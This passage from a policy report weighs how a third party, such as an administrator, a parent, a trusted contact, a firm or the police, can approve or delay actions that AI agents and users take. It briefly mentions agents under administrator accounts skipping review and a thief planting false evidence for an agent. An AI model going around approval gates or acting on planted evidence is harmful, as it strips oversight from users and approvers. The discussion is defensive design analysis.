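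The same separation should apply to changes to the rules. The builder of a ChatGPT workspace agent can turn off approvals for her own agent if the administrator hasn't intervened. In Claude's Enterprise plan, people who manage identity and access can widen their own access by editing their role, and Anthropic advises companies to reserve that permission for trusted security and IT staff.

Emergencies put pressure on people to skip approval. On GitHub, administrators can deploy without review unless the company disables this option. An agent running under an administrator's account might be able to do the same, which is a good reason to give agents separate accounts with fewer powers. Microsoft recommends keeping the Global Administrator role for emergencies and for tasks that no lesser role can do. DORA favors making the normal process fast enough for urgent changes too, which reduces the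 need for a bypass and how often staff use one.

### Employees who turn to unapproved tools

An employee may use a personal tool if her request to use one at work is refused or goes unanswered. Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026) reports that administrators receive no notification when an employee submits an agent for company-wide use in Microsoft 365, so a company needs another way to alert them. In August 2026, Microsoft began deleting agent requests that had been waiting since before June 1, according to a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365* (2026). Some employees had therefore waited at least 11 weeks for an answer. The notice doesn't give the number of requests.

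Companies can block some of the ways employees get around administrators. A ChatGPT Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to stop people from connecting company accounts to ChatGPT workspaces that the company hasn't authorized. With this block in place, the clerk at Hill Roofing couldn't link her work email to her personal ChatGPT account. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* describes a similar setting for Claude. OpenAI's version covers only certain apps and leaves existing connections in place. Neither setting would stop the clerk from downloading a customer list and uploading it to a personal account.

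Once she does that, the company loses both the approval check and the record of what the agent did. If strictness drives enough work outside the approval process, a strict gatekeeper can leave the company less protected than a moderately permissive one. How often this happens with agents is unknown, but a company can reduce the temptation by answering requests within a day or two and suggesting an approved tool whenever it refuses a request.

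## Parents as approvers

Parental control is probably the most common case of one person approving another's digital actions. Parents, like employers, usually own the account and pay the bills, and they don't need the child's permission to say no. But they have no training for the job and often no deputy, unlike a finance manager.

Most parental controls don't require the parent to approve individual actions. A filter blocks certain websites, and a time limit locks the tablet at 8 p.m. The parent sets both in advance, much as an administrator sets a policy. Monitoring software shows her what the child has done but doesn't let her prevent it. Only a few tools hold an action until the parent decides, and these are the closest analogy to an approval gate for an AI agent.

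### Ask to Buy and Family Link

Apple's Ask to Buy holds a child's purchases and downloads, including free apps, and notifies the parent, who can approve or decline them on her own device. If she doesn't answer within 24 hours, the request expires and the child has to ask again. Silence therefore works as a refusal, which does little harm when the child is waiting for a game.

Google's Family Link lets a parent require approval for everything a child gets from the Google Play store, only paid items, only in-app purchases, or nothing. This is a simple form of tiered review, although the tiers depend on how the child pays, not on how risky the app is.

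In both systems, the parent sees the store's description of the item. A child may say that a game costs $2, but the request shows the real price. Under Rosomakho's draft, the bank describes the transfer, so the daughter in the roof example would have the same advantage.

Both systems have gaps that could let an agent act without a parent's approval. Ask to Buy doesn't cover updates, so an app can change after the parent approves it. Family Link's purchase approvals cover only payments made through Google Play's billing system. An agent that bought something on a shop's website would bypass both.

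### In-app charges that no adult approved

Some early app stores let children spend money without an adult approving each charge. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over these charges.

After a parent entered her password to buy a game from Apple, her child could buy items inside the game for 15 minutes without the password. A single item could cost as much as $99.99. The FTC alleged that Apple hadn't told parents about the 15-minute window, and in January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million.

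Google at first required no password for purchases inside apps. When it added one in 2012, the prompt didn't show the amount, and entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes without entering it again. Google agreed in September 2014 to refund at least $19 million. Amazon also started without a password, then required one only for charges above $20, so a child could still make any number of smaller purchases. Amazon lost a federal court case over these charges in 2016. The next year, it dropped its appeal and made more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds.

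These sums show that the problem was large, but not what share of families it affected. FTC commissioner Joshua Wright voted against the Apple settlement partly because he thought the harm reached a tiny share of customers and the FTC hadn't properly weighed it against the convenience of the window for everyone else. The settlement still allowed Apple to offer such a window if the account holder knowingly agreed to it.

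A time limit would be a poor substitute for a spending limit on an AI agent, because software can make hundreds of purchases in 15 minutes. The cases also support the earlier point that an approval should show the amount, since a parent who thinks she is buying a $1 game hasn't agreed to a $99.99 item inside it.

The FTC's cases mainly support asking users to approve what their agents spend. They are weaker evidence for third-party approval because the parent was the account holder. The parent was in the user's position, and the child, who was spending the parent's money, was in the agent's. A parent is fully a third party only in cases like that of a teenager who wants to spend his own birthday money and whose parent can stop him.

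### Mixed results from research on parental controls

Research on parental controls is mostly about child safety and family relationships. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone, 2023) examines 40 studies in full, drawn from 1,656 articles found in five databases. Some studies found benefits, some found no effect, and some found harm. The review covers parental controls in general, so it can't show whether approving individual purchases works better than filtering or monitoring.

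The review also found that the use of controls depends on the ages and digital skills of parents and children, how involved the parents are, and how much they want to reduce online risks. This makes simple comparisons between families with and without controls unreliable. Children of involved parents may be safer with or without the software, and worried parents may install it because something has gone wrong.

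The poor results have plausible explanations. Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* attributes findings of no effect to children getting around the tools, and describes the harm as family conflict and a loss of trust. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that too much restriction and surveillance can damage the parent-child relationship and the child's sense of autonomy.

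*Safety vs. Surveillance*, a 2018 study by Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, analyzed 736 Google Play reviews of 37 safety apps, all written by children and teenagers. Of these reviews, 76% gave the app one star. The children complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy, and had hurt their relationships with their parents.

Children with no complaint have little reason to review an app that restricts them, so 76% is surely too high an estimate of the share of children who object. A low rating also doesn't prove that an app failed, since a child might give it one star for blocking a dangerous website. But the complaints do show why a child would look for a way around the software. A mother who resents her daughter's questions about every payment could likewise avoid them by paying through her bank's own app.

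*A matter of control or safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers, aged 13 to 17, about monitoring apps. Teenagers whose parents used more control faced more online risks. But teenagers who had been victims online were more likely to have parents who monitored them, so the risks may have led to the control. Strict control may instead drive teenagers to take more risks, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

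### How many parents use the controls

Estimates of how many parents use parental controls vary widely. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, cited by the Digital Wellness Lab, 72% of US parents of children aged 5 to 11 limited screen time with parental controls, and 75% checked which websites and apps their child used. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, about half of parents used controls on a child's tablet, and slightly fewer did on a phone.

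Account data can show much lower use of parental controls than surveys do. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's. That was about 2% of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Snapchat's users are older and parents who control the whole phone may see no need to link one app. Still, parents who say in a survey that they use parental controls may have set up only a few of them.

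The work involved is probably one reason. Parent Zone tested eight online services, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and needed an average of 79 minutes per service to turn on all the safety tools. A family that used all eight would need about ten and a half hours. In the previous year, 29% of the tools had also changed.

None of these figures measures how carefully parents review individual requests. Apple and Google don't appear to publish how many Ask to Buy or Family Link requests parents receive, how many they refuse, or how long they take to answer. Without that data, the most widely used parental approval systems provide little evidence about approval fatigue.

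### Teenagers who can review their parents

Akter and colleagues tried to make the arrangement more equal with an app called CO-oPS. It let parents and teenagers see the apps on each other's phones and the permissions those apps had, such as access to the camera or location. Either side could raise a concern with the other, but the app did not give them a veto over each other's choices.

The researchers tested CO-oPS with 19 pairs of parents and teenagers. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) reports that before using it, parents often checked their teenagers' phones by hand or used software to restrict new apps. Teenagers were usually the family's technical support, so they may have been better able than their parents to spot an app with excessive permissions. But they felt it wasn't their place to oversee their parents.

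The teenagers were reluctant to question their parents, so giving both the same controls didn't give them equal authority. The study was small and too short to show whether families would get used to joint oversight or whether it prevents harm. It does suggest a simple improvement for agents. If a daughter can see her mother's large payments, the mother could also see the daughter's. This might make the oversight less humiliating, although the mother may be just as reluctant to question her daughter.

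*Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) proposes extending this kind of oversight to relatives, friends, neighbors and colleagues. A larger group is more likely to include someone who recognizes a particular scam or app. It also exposes the person's choices to more people and can lead to social loafing, where each member does less because others share the task.

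### ChatGPT's parental controls

ChatGPT's parental controls cover some agent features, but they work as switches and not as approval gates. They apply to ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse websites to carry out tasks. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists two settings that limit what it can reach:

| Setting | What it allows | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser | ChatGPT Work can visit public websites in its own browser | On |
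| Codex network access | Code that ChatGPT Work runs can connect to online services | On |

A parent can also set quiet hours, during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. None of the listed controls lets a parent approve a single action. A parent who objects to one website has to turn off the cloud browser altogether, which also stops the teenager from using it for homework. Turning off network access for code doesn't affect search, plugins, connected apps or the cloud browser, so a parent who changes only that setting may leave the teenager with more access than she expects.

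OpenAI has an approval prompt for parents, but it applies to their own instructions. When a parent asks ChatGPT to change one of her teenager's settings, ChatGPT shows her the change and waits for her to select "Allow" or "Deny."

Parents can't read their teenager's conversations, but they may receive a notification about a serious safety concern. In July 2026, OpenAI expanded these notifications to cover accounts banned for violent activity. Some notifications, such as those about disordered eating, cover ordinary chats but not agent work in Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. None is meant to alert a parent that an agent is about to spend money or delete a file.

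The controls also depend on the teenager's cooperation. The teenager must accept the link between the accounts and can end it at any time. Ending it immediately removes the parent's control over the settings, though OpenAI notifies the parent. In this respect, the teenager's position is more like that of an adult with a trusted contact than that of a young child, even though a parent can still take away the phone.

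Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so two parents can't both supervise through their own accounts. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. Adults can then choose to use Trusted Contact, which doesn't give anyone else control over their settings. Since dots are for adults only, a parent has no official way to supervise a teenager's dot.

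### Consent for every app download in Texas

Texas law requires the kind of approval that Ask to Buy offers as an option. Under the state's App Store Accountability Act, an app store must check a user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the main federal law on children's online privacy covers only children under 13.

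The act sets unusually strict rules for consent. According to the court rulings collected in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), a store must get a parent's consent for each download or purchase and may not accept blanket consent. It must also show the app's age rating and the content behind that rating. If the app later changes significantly, such as by collecting new kinds of data or adding new purchases, the parent must consent again. This closes the gap that Ask to Buy leaves for updates.

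But the act has almost no tiers. Robert Pitman, the federal judge who first blocked it, noted that a dictionary or weather app needs the same consent as a social network. If a teenager downloads four apps a month and 30 of his apps change in an important way each year, his parent would get 78 requests a year, or about three every two weeks. Many parents could cope with that. An agent that sent 20 requests a day would produce 7,300 a year, so a ban on blanket consent would do far more damage if it applied to agents.

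Requiring new consent can also discourage useful changes. Google told the court that developers might delay safety updates if millions of minors then had to get new consent. Utah has since amended its similar law so that routine changes to an app's appearance don't require new consent, while new purchases and advertisements do. An agent's approval rules would need a similar distinction, so that a security fix doesn't have to wait for the daughter's approval but a new ability to send money does.

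The legal dispute is partly about how to classify an app download. In December 2025, Pitman compared the Texas law to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor could enter, and again before the minor could buy a book. He found that the law probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, instead treated downloads mainly as commercial transactions, reasoning that users exchange their data even for free apps and accept terms that children can't understand. On that view, Texas needs only a reasonable fit between the law and its aim of protecting children.

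The Fifth Circuit had already let the act take effect on May 28 while it considered the matter, and its June order kept the act in effect for the whole appeal. In July, the Supreme Court declined to step in. The appeals court heard arguments on August 4. Swift (2026) reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. There appears to have been no final decision by early December 2026, so Texas can enforce the act for now, but the courts may still strike it down.

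Three more states have passed similar laws. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives these dates:

| State | Start date | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since May 28, 2026 | Consent for each download, with no blanket consent |
| Alabama | January 1, 2027 | The attorney general can set rules for age checks |
| Utah | May 6, 2027 | Only private lawsuits can enforce it |
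| Louisiana | July 1, 2027 | Developers can rely on the app store's record of consent |

According to JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*, Alabama also applies its requirements to older accounts, whereas the first three laws cover only accounts created after they take effect. California's law has the phone's operating system send apps the user's age range, but Riley notes in *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* that it doesn't require parental consent.

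Both sides of the Texas dispute appeal to parents' rights. The Fifth Circuit emphasized that parents need accurate information to direct their children's upbringing. The students challenging the act argued that parents should be able to supervise their children as they see fit, ABC News reports. Their argument is strongest for a parent who trusts her 17-year-old and would approve all his downloads at once, because the act lets her block downloads but also requires her to decide on each one.

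Even a strict requirement that parents approve app downloads covers only one route to an app's content. Pitman observed that minors can still reach the same content through preinstalled apps such as Apple's Safari browser. A teenager who can't download an AI agent's app may still be able to use the agent on its website. Parents who do approve the app are also not approving each email the agent later sends or each file it deletes.

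### What carries over to adults

Of the lessons from parental approval, those about design apply best to adults. A daughter approving apps for her mother, like a parent approving them for a child, needs a new request when an approved app becomes able to do something riskier. Setup time should matter for adults too, because a mother who must spend an evening in the settings before her daughter can help may never finish.

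The approver's advantage in judgment carries over less well to adult children who approve actions for their parents. Most parents understand money better than a seven-year-old does, so a parent can be right to refuse a purchase in a game she knows nothing about. An adult daughter has no such general advantage over her mother, who may have dealt with roofers for 40 years. She may have a narrower one because she knows about a particular scam, or because she hasn't spent two weeks on the phone with the man running it.

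A parent's authority over a child doesn't extend to someone who approves actions for an adult. It comes from the law and from responsibility for the child, so a child who never agreed to Ask to Buy can't cancel it by objecting. An adult by default has the right to make her own decisions, including bad ones, so a daughter who wants a veto over her 74-year-old mother's decisions normally needs her mother's consent in advance. Imposing the veto because of the mother's age would be paternalistic, even if it saved her money.

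A child's authority over his own affairs should also grow with age. A parent might approve every download when the child is 8, only purchases at 13, and almost nothing at 17. The Texas act instead applies the same consent rule until the child turns 18. That is crude, but it makes clear when the parent's power ends. An older person's judgment may decline slowly, only for certain decisions, or never, and no set age marks when a daughter should start approving her mother's payments.

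## Trusted contacts and payment holds for older adults

When an American brokerage suspects that someone is trying to steal an older customer's savings, it may call a trusted contact the customer has named, but only the brokerage can stop the payment. Customers therefore give up less control by naming a trusted contact than they would by giving someone a veto.

FINRA, a nonprofit body that regulates brokerages and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the rules. Americans over 60 lost more than $4.8 billion to fraud in 2024, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026). For 2025, they reported more than $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI, according to Almazora's *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). Because many victims never report a fraud, the Federal Trade Commission adjusts for unreported losses and estimates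 that older Americans lost about $81.5 billion in 2024.

### What the contact and the firm can each do

Under FINRA's Rule 4512, a firm must make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact when anyone other than an institution opens an account. The rule covers customers of every age, and they can decline to name anyone. The firm may call the contact if it can't reach the customer, suspects that someone is exploiting her, or worries about her health or ability to manage her affairs. The contact can receive notice and offer the firm advice, but has no authority to trade, withdraw money or make decisions.

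Rule 2165 lets the firm place a hold on a sale of investments or a withdrawal. It covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes can't protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman keeps her savings at a brokerage and asks it to sell $9,000 of shares and send the money to a new payee. The firm can place a hold only if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited her or is trying to. That belief might come from her remark that a man from the fraud department is waiting on the other line, but her age alone isn't enough. Once the firm places a hold, it has two business days to notify the daughter and everyone authorized to use the account. It doesn't have to notify a contact it can't reach or reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation.

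The hold can then last longer in stages:

| Business days | What the firm needs in order to continue |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer |
| Up to 25 | An internal review that supports this belief |
| Up to 55 | A report to a state agency, regulator or court, and a continuing belief |
| Up to 145 (proposed) | No answer from the authority despite follow-up, and a continuing belief |

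An authority can end the hold sooner or ask the firm to extend it. The daughter cannot do either, though she can tell the firm that her mother's roof is fine, or that it leaks and the roofer is real. A trained employee makes the decision, and at present that employee must be in a supervisory, compliance or legal role. If the firm refuses to release the payment, the mother may be angry with the firm instead of her daughter, which is of some benefit to the family.

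The hold also works whether the customer or her AI agent makes the request. If the firm holds a withdrawal her agent requested, and she logs in and asks again, the firm can hold the second request on the same grounds. A veto built into the agent wouldn't stop her from making the request herself. The firm can only hold transactions in its own accounts, though, so she could still pay from an account elsewhere. Rule 2165 also doesn't cover ordinary bank accounts.

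FINRA's guidance lets a firm restrict a whole account only if it has a way to allow legitimate payments, such as regular bills. An agent's approval gate should also let such payments through, so that a suspicious payment for a roof doesn't delay the electricity bill.

### The August 2026 filing

On August 13, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a new rule, Rule 2166, and changes to both existing rules. The new rule would let a firm delay a suspicious payment or trade by an adult of any age for up to 10 business days. FINRA (2026) calls this a "speed bump" and says it covers frauds including identity theft and account takeovers. In January, FINRA had suggested five days, but firms and advocacy groups wanted longer, partly to give staff time to meet customers in person.

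The speed bump lets the firm delay a payment but not veto it. FINRA wants the firm to use the time to reach the customer away from the scammer, explain the kind of fraud it suspects, and persuade her not to go ahead. If she still wants to pay after 10 business days, the delay expires unless a regulator, another agency or a court extends it. This seems well suited to stopping a thief who depends on urgency. It may work less well on the caller in the roof example, who has already spent two weeks on the phone with the mother and would have to wait only two more.

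Firms could choose whether to use the new rule. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for brokerages and banks, supports that choice, while PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants an explicit duty to delay. SIFMA also objects to having to notify the trusted contact when the firm hasn't identified any vulnerability in the customer. That objection has some merit, since a 35-year-old who named his brother as a contact years ago may not expect the firm to call his brother about a cryptocurrency purchase. But a capable adult deceived by a scammer can need an outside opinion as much as a frail one, and he can't ask for it if he doesn't know he needs it.

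The filing would raise the longest hold for older and impaired customers from 55 business days (11 weeks) to 145 (29 weeks). Adult protective services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse, often need more time. Their national association told FINRA that investigating financial exploitation can take longer than a year.

FINRA also relies on a survey of firms from 2020, when the limit was 25 business days. About 53% of the firms that answered said they had been unable to resolve a matter within that time. For matters that ran over, about 59% of firms reported an average of 51 to 100 days. FINRA concludes that about 28% of firms face matters lasting more than 50 days, although multiplying those two figures gives about 31%. It also concludes that most matters end within the current 55 days, but the survey is a poor basis for that conclusion because it counts firms rather than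 cases, so a firm with 200 suspicious withdrawals a year has the same weight as a firm with one.

Oddly, a firm could use the longer extensions only if the authority hadn't answered its questions, so a customer might go without her money for six months because an agency is short of staff. Under the filing, the firm would have to notify the trusted contact once the hold passed 55 days, which would at least give someone outside the firm a reason to press the agency for an answer. The American Securities Association, another trade group, considers 145 days excessive in many cases. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* reports that the group suggested partial holds, limits on trading, or closer monitoring instead. A partial hold could work well for the roof payment, because the firm could release a $1,000 deposit, enough for a real roofer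 to order materials, and keep the other $8,000 until someone had spoken to him.

The SEC doesn't appear to have decided on FINRA's proposal yet. Comments were due by September 30, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026). The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* list shows decisions on other FINRA filings up to November 23, but none on this one, and FINRA's *Notices* had announced no new hold rules by the start of December. The last change to Rule 2165 took from June 9, 2021 to January 25, 2022, according to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022). At the same pace, a decision would come around the end of March 2027. Until the SEC decides, the limit remains 55 business days and Rule 2166 is only a proposal.

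### How many investors have named someone

In a 2024 survey by FINRA's foundation, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. Of those without one, 81% didn't recall being asked, and 49% said they were willing to name one.

About 43% of all investors have no trusted contact and don't recall being asked for one, and about 26% have no contact but would name one. If every willing investor did so, the share with a contact would rise from 42% to about 68%. That is probably too optimistic, since people often agree in surveys to things they never do. Some of those who don't recall being asked may have skipped the question on a long form, which would still suggest that the request is easy to overlook.

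This is better uptake than a setting buried in an agent's menu would probably get, but firms have to actively ask, and they still reach fewer than half of investors. A company that adds trusted contacts to an agent should probably ask for one when the user first connects a bank account, because the reason is obvious then.

FINRA's filing suggests two more ways to raise the figure. Firms could use the term "emergency contact," which people already know from school and hospital forms, and they could let a customer name one person for all her accounts at a firm. Some customers now name a contact for one account and overlook the others. Users would face the same problem on a larger scale with an agent connected to a dozen services, so one choice should cover them all unless the user wants different people for different services. FINRA expects the familiar term to make customers more comfortable,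 which sounds right, but it might also lead a daughter to expect a call only if her mother is in hospital. The invitation would still have to explain what the contact may be asked to do.

None of these figures measures how often a call to a contact prevented a loss. The 42% includes contacts even if their phone numbers have changed. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, asked FINRA to clarify how firms should use and verify these designations.

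### State laws that let firms report, call and delay

The best evidence on whether such powers reduce exploitation comes from state laws. NASAA published a model law in 2016, and many states passed versions of it in different years. Under the model law, staff must report suspected exploitation to state authorities. They may also tell a person the customer named, and the firm may delay a payment. The model law also protects firms from lawsuits if they do these things in good faith.

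*Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023) estimates the laws' effects by comparing states that passed them at different times. In an example with invented numbers, one state passes the law in 2017, and its cases fall from 100 a month to 90. A similar state waits until 2019, and in the meantime its cases rise from 100 to 105. If the first state's cases would also have risen to 105 without the law, the law prevented 15 cases a month. Comparing the first state's cases before and after the law would give an estimate of 10.

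Both of the study's measures of exploitation fell after states adopted the laws. The effects were larger for isolated people, and complaints did not rise.

The estimated size of the effect changed between drafts of the paper, so its direction is more reliable than any single percentage. Such estimates can change when researchers add years of data, define the outcome differently or choose other comparison states. The choice of comparison states can matter a great deal. Until about 2020, the usual method also compared states that passed a law with states that had passed one earlier. If a law's effect grows over time, the earlier states are still improving, which makes the later law look weaker than it is.

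The method also assumes that states didn't pass the laws when exploitation was about to change anyway. A legislature might act after a run of terrible cases, and the number of cases might then have fallen without a law. Many states acted in different years, which makes this less likely to explain the whole result but doesn't rule it out.

The lack of a rise in complaints is mildly reassuring about false blocks, because some customers would surely have complained if firms had begun to hold large numbers of legitimate payments. But others would have moved their money elsewhere without complaining, which FINRA acknowledges but can't measure. An agent's user could avoid holds even more easily, by switching off the approval rule or paying by hand.

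The main limitation of this evidence for AI agents is that states adopted the powers as a package. When a state lets a firm call a customer's daughter and hold the money starting on the same day, researchers can't tell from a fall in exploitation which of the two helped. Most of the fall might come from the call, because the daughter persuades her mother, or from the hold, because the mother has time to sleep and call her bank on the number printed on her card. The duty to report changed too, and staff paid more attention.

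To separate the effect of the hold from the effect of calling the trusted contact, a company would have to randomly assign suspicious payments to holds of equal length, with or without a call. It could also measure the effect of the hold by adding a third group with no hold, but it would then be releasing payments it suspected, which would be hard to defend to anyone who lost their savings.

### Training the person who takes the request

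Staff can use a hold only if they notice something is wrong. AARP, an American organization for people over 50, offers banks and credit unions a training program called BankSafe, which teaches employees to recognize and respond to exploitation. In a study of 1,816 employees, those with the training saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for those without it.

The difference is more than twelvefold, but averages like these can depend on a few large stopped transfers. In a group of 1,000 employees, stopping a single $200,000 transfer adds $200 to the average, almost a quarter of the $865. It is also hard to tell how much money an employee saved, because the customer might have changed her mind anyway or sent the money the next day. If employees record their own cases, training may also lead them to record a larger share. The averages don't show how many customers making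 legitimate payments had to answer awkward questions.

The study tested training, not trusted contacts, so it supports only the conclusion that people who handle payments can miss fraud in front of them and get better at spotting it with instruction. A daughter who approves her mother's payments has had no such training. A ten-minute course for new contacts would cost little to provide and could cover what scammers posing as a fraud department say and why they tell victims to keep quiet. Researchers would need to test whether it works for relatives, who see one suspicious payment every few years and may have forgotten the lesson by then.

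A teller also sees things that an agent's approval screen leaves out, such as a customer who stays on the phone throughout the transaction or can't say what the money is for. The agent could ask the user whether anyone has told her to move the money or keep it secret, and pass her answers to the approver. Users who have been coached on how to answer these questions will lie, but some users won't have been coached on them.

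### Payment delays in Britain and police orders in Singapore

Britain and Singapore also delay payments by people who may be acting under a scammer's influence, and neither limits this to older adults.

| Measure | Who can stop the payment | Whom it covers | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Brokerage | People aged 65 or over, or with an impairment | 55 business days |
| Proposed Rule 2166 | Brokerage | Adults of any age | 10 business days |
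| UK payment rules | Bank or payment company | Customers of any age | End of the fourth business day after the order |
| Singapore's Protection from Scams Act | Police | Individuals of any age | 30 days, renewable up to five times |

A British bank normally has to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, it has been able to delay a transfer by up to three more business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must use the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and must explain the delay to the customer. The bank pays any interest or late fees the customer owes because of the delay.

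That last rule would be a good one for agents because it compensates the customer for a false block and gives the bank a reason to finish its checks quickly. A daughter who can veto her mother's payments has no such financial reason to decide quickly, and it would be absurd to fine her for leaving a legitimate payment waiting. But the company running the approval process could cover a late fee when its reviewer caused the delay.

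National fraud totals can't show how well the British delays work, because earlier in the same month Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. That gave banks a strong reason to stop scams, so any later fall in losses could come from either change. Data on the delayed payments themselves would be more useful, especially the share that customers cancelled after talking to the bank.

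Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 1, 2025, police who reasonably believe that a person is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict her accounts. Parliament meant this as a last resort for people who won't believe the police, their bank or their own family. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. It can cover transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. The person can ask for access to money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

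This order is much closer to a veto than anything in the American rules. A worried daughter can go to the police, but she can't issue the order herself. An official who doesn't stand to inherit makes the decision. The order can also cover more than one bank, so the mother can't get around it by switching to another app, as she could if her daughter's veto applied only to an agent. Few families would want to involve the police over a $9,000 roof, though, and the act makes most sense when someone is about to lose nearly everything.

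Changes in Singapore's national scam figures are hard to attribute to the act, because reported losses were already lower in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, before the police could issue any orders. A fairer test would be how many people who received orders still sent the money once the restriction ended, which would help show whether the orders changed their minds or only delayed the payments.

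### How long a hold should last

The limits in the table run from four business days in Britain to about six months in Singapore, if the police renew an order five times. A simple calculation shows why no single length suits every payment. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it is, and *d* the daily cost of waiting if it is honest. Extending a hold by *n* days is worthwhile if it raises the chance of preventing the fraud by more than

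(1 − *p*) · *d* · *n* / (*p* · *L*)

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that the $9,000 payment is fraudulent, and each business day of waiting costs an honest customer $20 in damage from the leak. A hold of 10 business days then has an expected cost of 0.7 × $20 × 10 = $140. If the hold has a 40% chance of stopping a fraud, it prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.4 × $9,000 = $1,080, so it is worth placing.

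Extending the hold from 10 days to 55 would cost another $630. To justify that, the extra 45 days would have to raise the chance of stopping the fraud by more than 23 percentage points. They might if a state investigator were about to call, but probably not if the only plan were to give the mother more time to think.

The facts the firm learns in the first few days matter more than the formula. If the daughter confirms that the roof leaks and finds the same account number on an old bill, *p* might drop to 5%. The extra 45 days would then have to improve the odds by 190 percentage points, which is impossible, so the firm should release the money. A contact is most useful to an honest user in cases like this because she can end a false block with one phone call, though people usually think of her as someone who stops payments.

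With $300,000 at stake and *p* still at 30%, the extra 45 days need to improve the odds by only 0.7 points at the same daily cost. But the daily cost may be far higher, for instance if the mother is buying an apartment and could lose her deposit. Given these numbers, the American Securities Association's call for holds that fit the facts of each case makes sense. The sums can also be very large. Edward Jones froze a $3 million account before it supported the new rules.

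An agent could shorten a hold by collecting evidence while it waits. It could search old email for earlier invoices from the same roofer and look up his business registration. The approver would still have to confirm the important facts herself, because a thief who has already fooled the agent may have planted false evidence for it to find.

### People with nobody to name

The people who would gain most from a trusted contact may be the least able to name one. Scammers look for lonely people, and a widower without children may have nobody he would trust with news of his bank account. Someone who has lunch with her sister every week will probably mention a man claiming to be from her bank's fraud department, whether or not she has formally named her sister as a trusted contact.

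In FINRA's survey, about 27% of investors neither had a trusted contact nor said they would be willing to name one. That is a rough upper limit on the share of investors who have nobody to name, since some of the 27% presumably have family but want to keep their finances private. The survey covers people with investments, who tend to be richer than average. Some people who are willing to name a contact may also have no suitable person to choose. For example, a woman in a long online romance with a scammer might name the scammer.

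Carlin, Umar and Yi found that isolated people benefited more from the laws, which is encouraging for customers who have no trusted contact. The result doesn't prove that the laws work without a contact, because an isolated person may still have a son in another city whom the firm can call. But a firm can report a suspicion and hold a payment even if the customer has named no one. For a person who talks to almost nobody, a call from the brokerage may be the first outside opinion she hears. A user who has named no one can get the same help from an AI agent only if some organization employs people to make the call.

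If large payments to strangers require a contact's approval, a user without a contact must either give up those payments or switch the protection off. This is a good reason not to build an agent's protection entirely around a named person. Monzo's backup checks don't solve this problem, because they only confirm who is paying. A short hold for all users would protect a deceived user better. Monzo's hold on payments in suspected job scams reduced losses without involving a relative.

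The hold doesn't involve anybody who knows the user's life. A trained stranger can explain how fake fraud departments operate, but she doesn't know whether the user's roof needs repair. An accountant, lawyer or neighbor could fill part of this gap, but a professional will charge, and a neighbor will learn more about the user's money than either of them may like. A charity or credit union could supply volunteers, as some run telephone lines for lonely people, but it would have to vet them carefully before letting them discuss anybody's savings.

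The gap also makes it harder to measure whether trusted contacts work. Users who have named a daughter will probably lose less to fraud than users who have named no one, even if the feature does nothing, because they already have a daughter who keeps in touch with them. A company that compared these two groups would therefore credit the feature with the effects of family support. It could get a better answer by inviting a random half of its new users to name a contact, then comparing the fraud losses of everyone it invited, including those who declined, with those of everyone it didn't.

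## The objection from paternalism

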